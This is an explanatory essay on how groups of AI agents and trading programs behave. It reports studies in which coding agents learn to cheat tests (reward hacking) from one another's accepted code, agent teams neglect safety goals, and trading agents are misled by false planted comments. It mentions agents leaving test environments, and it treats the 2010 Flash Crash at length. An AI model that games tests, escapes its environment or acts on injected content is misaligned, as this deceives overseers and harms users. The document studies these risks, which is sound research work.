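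Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found a different ranking of models in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026). They trained small open models until these often cheated, then showed other models examples of the trained models' passing code. After seeing ten examples from one of the trained agents, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85 per cent of its submissions and Claude Opus 5 in 17 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost never did.

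The studies tested different versions of the models on different kinds of cheat, so they do not contradict each other, but they do make it unsafe to call one company's models honest in general. Low copying can also mean that a model failed to understand or carry out the trick, as Hu and colleagues point out. GPT-5.5's good record also depended on the test. When its first attempt failed and it received the error report, it cheated in 15 per cent of cases after seeing three examples and in 25 per cent after seeing ten.

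### Tests that include the group

A test of gpt-5.6-luna alone would have led a developer to expect little cheating in its teams, but its cheating rate rose steadily with the number of accepted cheats it could see. A developer can measure that relationship without running a team, by showing a prepared record to one agent at a time. This method resembles forecasting whether a thousand agents will agree from one agent's measured tendency to follow the majority.

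For example, gpt-4.1 cheated 9 per cent of the time with no cheat in the record and 86 per cent of the time with one. If agents choose independently in the first round, the chance that at least one cheats is 31 per cent in a team of 4 and 78 per cent in a team of 16. Assuming that any first-round cheat leads 86 per cent of the team to cheat in the second round, about a third of agents in teams of 4 and 70 per cent in teams of 16 should cheat in that round. Vaid did not test this forecast by running such teams with gpt-4.1. The forecast is also only an average across teams, and whether cheating spreads in a particular team depends largely on whether any agent happens to cheat in the first round.

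Hu and colleagues derived a condition for when cheating grows. They consider agents that each see *k* earlier submissions that passed the tests. Let *θ* be the chance that an agent cheats successfully after seeing exactly one cheat among them, and *u* the chance that it solves the problem honestly when it sees none. While cheats are rare, each round multiplies their share of the passing submissions by approximately

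*R* = *kθ*/*u*.

Suppose each agent sees five passing submissions (*k* = 5), has a 10 per cent chance of copying a cheat it sees (*θ* = 10 per cent), and 1 per cent of passing submissions are cheats. About 5 per cent of agents will see a cheat, and 0.5 per cent will copy it. If 80 per cent solve the problem honestly, cheats make up only about 0.6 per cent of the next round's passing work, and cheating dies out. If the problem is so hard that only 30 per cent solve it, the share rises to about 1.7 per cent and cheating spreads, even though the agents are no more willing to cheat.

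Researchers can estimate *θ* and *u* by testing one agent at a time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, the estimated *R* was above 1 when the examples contained comments that justified the cheat. Cheating did increase when successive copies of this model learned from one another's code. The formula assumes that no agent cheats without an example, which was false in Vaid's networks. His task was also close to the worst case, because honest work could never pass and so could not dilute the cheats.

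Testing a single agent with a prepared record may still be a poor way to predict how a live group will behave. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026), groups of 12 agents repeatedly decided whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. The agents met in random pairs and remembered their last five meetings. For one alert, a forecast based on showing invented memories to a single agent overestimated the group's dismissal rate by 18 percentage points.

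The researchers did better by watching ordinary groups and recording how often agents dismissed the alert when they remembered zero, one, two or more earlier dismissals. They used these figures to forecast what would happen if they replaced some members with agents that always dismissed it.

| Agents that always dismiss, out of 12 | Forecast for the others | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 61% |
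| 4 | 65% | 66% |
| 5 | 68% | 68% |

The same method predicted the results for groups of 24 and 48 to within five points, but a constant guess of 65 per cent would also have come within about five points of all three results in the table. Magistrali and Shani used one small model and instructed the agents to match their partners, so they have not shown that the method works for agents writing software.

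Teams of coding agents can differ from single agents in less regular ways. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found across 12 tasks that teams met business goals better than single agents but followed ethical specifications less well. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) later looked for the cause in *Aligning AI Teams*. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, asking each for software with a safety goal and a business goal that could not both be fully met.

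One task was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the percentage of sepsis cases caught was 59 points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, a team using the same model scored only 3 points lower on safety than the single agent. Of five models, Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task, so even testing a whole team on one task may not predict how it will do on another.

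The sepsis teams often failed because each coder kept to its own part. The teams were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program, notice that it was missing patients, and fix it. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents, though they explained the news results less well. Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

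### The shared environment

Training good agents may not be enough if the same agent can be honest or dishonest depending on what surrounds it. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Ben Bariach and Harry Law (2026) compare AI agents to a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and ten carry on and return with a full catch. The next day, fewer captains may heed the warning. Laws and reputations give careful human captains some protection, but AI agents have few such institutions. The essay likens their position to Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which people live in distrust because no common power restrains them.

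Bariach and Law define "unruly swarms" as populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that remains unpredictable even if each agent is aligned, meaning that it acts on human values. They argue that a group of aligned agents may not be aligned as a group, and that real environments will also contain agents that are badly aligned or deliberately harmful. They want as much investment in the conditions under which agents interact as in the agents themselves. In *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), Andrea Baronchelli, who co-wrote the study in which agents settled on a shared word, calls whether a single model behaves well "the wrong size" of question. He prefers several institutions with different powers to a single sovereign.

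Vaid's results support part of this argument. A label, a warning or one sentence in the instructions changed how often the same model cheated, without any retraining. But the results do not test the mechanism in the fishing story, where honest boats lose money to dishonest ones, because Vaid's agents were not competing in this way. The choice of model also matters a great deal, since Claude Opus 5.5 stayed honest under the conditions that led other models to cheat. Bariach and Law accept that safer agents make a safer environment.

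The psychologist Michael Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, distinguishes swarms, whose members react to their neighbours, from tribes, which share norms and keep records. Vaid's networks were more like swarms, and his teams with labelled records were somewhat like tribes. The records did more damage than the networks, because everyone who opened them saw an official acceptance, which made later warnings largely ineffective.

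Agents left their test environments in several incidents in 2026, so these concerns are no longer confined to experiments. Yet developers still publish few tests of groups of agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson found only two examples in the reports companies release with new models: some basic tests of what groups of Claude Opus 5 agents can do, and a simulated business competition.

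For shared records, Vaid proposes that a system should accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents' warnings should reach the team before then. Hu and colleagues gave separate agents the power to reject code. This stopped most cheats, but even the agents that let almost none through rejected some honest solutions.

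## The Flash Crash of 2010: a market of people and trading programs

Financial markets combined people and programs long before anyone built a team of coding agents. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. The fall temporarily erased almost $1 trillion of market value, and no economic news could explain it. The Flash Crash is an unusually good test of prediction because researchers later obtained records of individual traders' activity that day and on the three previous days.

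### From 2:32 to 3:08 in the afternoon

Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, wrote the main official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. It traces the crash to the market for E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. One contract was then worth about $55,000. An investor who owns many shares and fears a fall can sell E-minis as insurance, because a profit on the contracts will offset losses on the shares.

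Prices had been falling all day, and offers to buy were getting scarcer. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly this would complete the order.

At first there were enough buyers. Some were long-term investors, and others were arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis and sold the equivalent shares, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, also bought, but they rarely hold anything for long and soon wanted to sell. They often sold to one another. In fourteen seconds shortly before 2:45:28, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

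This rapid passing of contracts probably made the selling program sell faster. Suppose investors trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then raise the volume to 40,000 by trading among themselves, the program will sell 3,600, even though nobody new wants to own any.

The steepest fall began at about 2:42, and E-minis lost nearly 5 per cent in three and a half minutes. By 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and by 3:08 it had almost recovered.

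Many individual shares reached their most extreme prices after the pause. Shares in the consulting company Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49, and at $39.51 a minute later. At one point Apple's shares traded at almost $100,000 each. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40.

In its reply to the report, CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said that its systems had worked properly and that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume. But volume counts a contract every time it changes hands, so a better measure of whether the sale was too large is how many contracts the buyers were willing to keep.

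### Sixteen traders who behaved as usual

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues measured this in *The Flash Crash* (2017), using confidential records of more than 15,000 accounts. They looked for accounts that had traded throughout the three days before the crash without ever holding a large position. They classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest, nearly 200 on a typical day, as market makers. Because they sorted the accounts by earlier behaviour, a trader's actions during the crash could not affect which group it was in.

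They then compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in the price. High-frequency traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell. They were also good at trading just before the price changed. On the earlier days they made 34 per cent of the purchases in which a buyer accepted a standing offer, but 58 per cent of the last hundred such purchases before a price rise. While prices collapsed on 6 May, the relationship between holdings and price showed no significant change overall for high-frequency traders, but it did change for market makers.

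A statistical test can miss a real change. The researchers also had data only on completed trades, so they would not have seen a trader withdraw offers. The high-frequency traders' share of trading volume did fall, from 34 per cent to 29. Still, there is no sign that their programs suddenly started behaving strangely.

Their ordinary behaviour was enough to make a crash possible because they could absorb only a limited amount of selling. Over all four days, the 16 together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought.

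Suppose the high-frequency traders buy whatever is offered until they hold 4,000 contracts, and after that sell one contract for each one they buy. If investors sell 3,000 more contracts than they buy, the traders buy the extra 3,000 and wait for buyers, and the price hardly moves. If investors sell 30,000 more than they buy, the traders absorb only 4,000, and the sellers have to cut the price until others will buy the remaining 26,000. The traders follow the same rule in both cases, but anyone who had studied them only on quiet days would have seen them keep the market steady.

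The traders could fail as a group without changing their behaviour, unlike Vaid's coding agents. A forecaster could not have seen the danger without comparing the traders' combined limit with the size of a sale that only the seller knew about.

### Spoofing, broken links and late prices

In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes his method. A program placed four to six very large sell orders a little above the current price, and moved them whenever the price moved so that hardly anyone could accept them. It did this more than 81,000 times on the day of the crash. The orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all offers to sell, and Sarao admitted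 they contributed to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers.

The regulators' original report did not blame spoofing, but that is weak evidence in his favour. According to Treasury & Risk (2015), the economist who oversaw the CFTC's work said investigators had records of every order but had not looked for spoofing.

*The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) examined all the orders to the millisecond and found that those as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no effect on later prices. Sarao had also cancelled his orders at 2:40, before the steepest fall. In UC Santa Cruz's *New paper examines the details behind stock market 'flash crash'* (2016), Aldrich said the spoofing allegations were "100 percent correct", but the study concludes that spoofing is highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the large sale in an already unsettled market is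 enough to explain it. The researchers cannot rule out that some trading programs monitored distant orders and withdrew because of them.

Another explanation is that arbitrage stopped between E-minis and SPY, a fund that also tracks the S&P 500 but trades like a share. When E-minis become cheaper than SPY, an arbitrageur buys E-minis and sells SPY, which in effect connects the E-mini seller with buyers in the stock market. Without arbitrage, a large seller can reach only the buyers in one market. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, offer "suggestive evidence" that this happened.

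At the widest point, sellers offered E-minis for over 1 per cent less than buyers bid for SPY, a gap that arbitrageurs would normally close at once. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen adds that the shares whose prices first diverged across exchanges were the first to crash. He estimates that the breakdown cost the large seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

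*Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) proposes using such gaps as an alarm, since they became unusually large seconds before the fall. The evidence comes from the day of the crash and the shares it hit hardest. To judge the alarm, an exchange would also need to know how often it goes off when no crash follows.

Arbitrageurs may have had a good reason to stop. Aldrich and colleagues found that public reports of SPY trades were increasingly delayed, eventually by 90 seconds. The delays began at about the same time as the crash, and prices started to recover just after the late reports began to carry a label. A trader who cannot tell whether a price is current would be sensible to stay out. But heavy trading could also have caused the delays, and the researchers had not determined which came first.

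These explanations are compatible. The evidence is strongest for the large sale and the traders' small capacity, and a breakdown of arbitrage would explain why buyers in other markets did not step in. Spoofing could have made buyers more nervous, but it probably was not decisive. Yueshen says that the true cause remains unknown.

### Rules with no short cut

According to some general arguments, nobody could have forecast the crash even with better information. One is that the crash was weakly emergent or, in Stephen Wolfram's term, computationally irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld explain in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that there is no faster way to find an irreducible system's state after a million steps than to work through all million.

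Their examples are rows of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules of this kind. Under rule 128, a cell becomes 1 only if all three values are 1. A row of 1,001 ones with zeros on either side therefore loses a 1 from each end at every step, and we can tell without running the rule that the last 1 will disappear at step 501.

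Under rule 110, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1. The rule looks simple, but with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that a computer can. A general short cut for rule 110 would therefore be a short cut for every computation, so there isn't one.

Irreducibility does not rule out forecasting by fast simulation. If an exchange had a perfect copy of the market that could run twenty minutes of trading in one minute, it would have nineteen minutes' warning, even though the copy went through every step. Nobody had such a copy in 2010, because the trading programs were secret, as Aldrich and colleagues point out, and people's decisions are even harder to reproduce. Not knowing how the programs and people would behave explains the surprise well enough, so it is hard to blame irreducibility, which nobody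 has proved for markets.

Even a perfect copy needs an accurate starting point. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office, where each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. If each collision doubled the error in a forecast, predicting ten collisions further ahead would require a starting measurement about a thousand times as accurate.

Stop-loss orders, instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, can make a market just as sensitive. Suppose a share costs $100, nine investors have stop-loss orders at $99, $98 and so on down to $91, and each sale lowers the price by a dollar. One ordinary sale takes the price to $99, which triggers the first order, and each order then triggers the next until the price reaches $90. If the investor with the order at $95 has cancelled it, the fall ends at $95. Without the ordinary sale, the price stays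 at $100. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that the real market was in a similar state, and that any of the millions of actions that day might have set off the collapse.

### Three cells at a time

We can predict the temperature of an office without tracking its molecules. Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for similarly rough but reliable descriptions of their rows of cells, using a procedure called coarse-graining. They grouped neighbouring cells, discarded some of the detail, and checked whether what remained followed a simple rule of its own.

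Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. Suppose we divide the row into groups of three cells and call a group full if all three are 1. Under this rule, three ones in a row can arise only from five in a row one step earlier, seven two steps earlier and nine three steps earlier. So a group is full after three steps only if it and both neighbouring groups were full at the start.

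The groups behave like cells under rule 128. If nine groups in a row are full and their neighbours are not, seven will be full after three steps, five after six, and none after fifteen. A forecaster can be certain of this without knowing what the rest of the row will look like.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules, although some of these were as complicated as the original. The result is also limited because rule 110 was the only rule anyone had proved irreducible, and its predictable description is trivial: the pattern 01010 never appears after the start. Rule 146 has a more useful description, but the rule may not be irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld did show that an irreducible system can have a useful description, using an artificial example in which each cell has two parts. One part follows rule 110 and the other rule 128, so a forecaster who cares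 only about the second can ignore the first.

For a market, the difficulty is choosing what to ignore. Someone who recorded only the opening and closing prices on 6 May would have seen a bad day but no crash. A daily average would also leave out this kind of rare failure, which is the kind that matters most.

A better coarse description would compare the number of contracts for sale with the number that traders can absorb. This would have shown that selling 75,000 contracts within minutes was dangerous, because the usual intermediaries together never held more than 6,000. Nobody could have used it to predict when the crash would happen, how low prices would fall, or what would happen to Accenture's shares. It is also easy to choose the right quantities in hindsight. Aldrich and colleagues compared the crash with an afternoon in August 2011 when the market was also under stress and prices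 followed a similar path for much of the hour. The exchange handled more messages that day than ever before, but the market did not crash. Someone watching only prices and message traffic could have confused the two days.

### A five-second limit

An exchange can also make behaviour more predictable by forbidding some of it. The safeguard stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds when a chain of stop-loss orders was about to move the price by more than 6 index points, or about half a per cent. During the pause, traders could still place, change and cancel orders. The exchange then reopened trading with an auction that set a new starting price.

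In the example with nine stop-loss orders, a rule that pauses trading after a sudden fall of $3 will stop the fall at $97. The rule works whether or not the investor at $95 has cancelled their order, and the exchange doesn't have to know that the orders exist. During the pause, people who think the share is worth $100 have time to offer to buy it. Similarly, a proof checker makes a collective of mathematicians reliable without anyone having to predict what its members will write.

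But the limit guarantees only that one sort of jump will be interrupted. E-minis had lost nearly 5 per cent, roughly 50 points, before the safeguard stopped them, because it responded to a sudden jump and not to the total of many smaller falls. It also sets no lowest price. If nobody wants to buy after the first pause, the price can fall another 6 points, and then 6 more. If bad news has made the shares worth less, a pause only delays the correct price, and traders who expect one may rush to sell before it starts.

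The most serious gap in 2010 was that the limit covered only one market. The pause in Chicago did not apply to the exchanges where Accenture's shares fell to one cent three and a half minutes later. The pause may not even have caused the recovery in E-minis. Aldrich and colleagues think that the labelling of late price reports, which began shortly after the pause, may have caused it, or that the labelling may itself have depended on the pause.

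### Language models as traders

Other flash crashes have happened since, including one in 2013 after hackers used a news agency's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House. Traders who rely on the same false information can all make the same mistake. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models make this danger worse.

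They first gave seven models 64 descriptions of a market and recorded how much each model would buy or sell. After they removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, the remainders were correlated between models. By the formula that limits the accuracy of a crowd of forecasters, averaging even a very large number of such models would leave about half of a single model's variance. The correlation was higher between models that did better on general tests of ability, but sharing a developer made no clear difference.

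This is less evidence than it appears, because the 21 pairs in the analysis came from only seven models. The remaining part of a decision is also not necessarily a mistake, since two good traders may both respond to a recent trend because it is sensible.

The researchers next simulated a market for a single asset over 100 rounds. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. The language models could see a signal of this value, and they traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The more of the traders were language models, the closer the price stayed to the true value. With only language models trading, the average error depended on how strongly each model responded to a gap:

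| Model | Response to a gap between price and value | Average pricing error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

One number per model was enough to rank the groups, as it was for the agents that chose between two letters, but three models are too few to establish a law.

The result reversed when every agent received eight comments per round claiming that the signal was 25 to 30 per cent too high. Suppose the true value is 120 and the price is 100. An agent that believes the comments and takes 30 per cent off the signal gets 84, so it sells when it should buy. Adding such agents made prices worse, and when only language models traded, the error was five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42 per cent of the time, against 100 per cent when the comments were harmless.

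A forecaster who had tested these agents with accurate information would have expected them to steady the market. As in 2010, it was hard to predict from the members' usual behaviour what they would do in an unusual situation. But here a developer could have found the problem by showing one agent the false comments.

The experiment probably exaggerates the danger to real markets. The comments were unanimous and included instructions to trade on the lower estimate, and the only other traders acted at random. In a real market, a fund that doubted the comments could buy the asset for 100 and later sell it for 120, and its purchases would push the price back up. How much this helps depends on whether the fund has enough money and whether the same comments influence its own models. The claim in the paper's title that better models create riskier systems rests mainly on the correlations, since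 the market simulations compared only a few models.

### Instability without a goal

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use the Flash Crash as an example of destabilising dynamics. In a feedback loop, such as the one between trading volume and the selling program, the result of one action causes the next. In chaos, tiny differences grow until forecasts fail. In a phase transition, a small outside change, such as the arrival of a few new agents, abruptly alters how the whole system behaves. Hammond and colleagues also warn that competition favours agents too fast for people to supervise, and that thousands of apparently different agents may act together if they run on the same few models.

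The evidence of danger is stronger for feedback loops, which have caused real losses, than for chaos. Chaos is common in mathematical models of agents that learn from one another, and in some models it becomes the norm as the number of agents grows. But Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of it among the most advanced AI systems.

Hammond and colleagues treat emergent agency as a separate risk. A group might acquire a dangerous ability that none of its members has, for example if one program plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules and a third makes chemicals. It might also acquire a goal. A social network's moderation programs could together push users towards one political view, although each only removes unpopular posts or is designed to keep people reading. Like Jørgensen and colleagues, Hammond and colleagues would say that a group has a goal if assuming one helps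 to predict its behaviour. They call this part of their account speculative, and in 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

No goal assigned to the market as a whole would have helped anyone predict that, during the Flash Crash, Accenture's share price would fall to one cent and recover within a minute. A collective can therefore do great damage without having a goal, and a test for hidden group goals would not have given any warning.

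Hammond and colleagues suggest extending the idea of a trading pause to other groups of agents. Regulators could require agents to stop interacting, or return to an earlier strategy, when the system's behaviour crosses a threshold. They could also limit how many agents interact, or stop developers from updating them all at once. If 1,000 trading agents run on the same model and its developer updates 100 of them a day, a harmful change will affect only a tenth of them on the first day, and people will have a chance to notice it before it reaches the rest. Staggering updates would not have protected the traders in Ross's simulation, who went wrong because they all read the same false comments.
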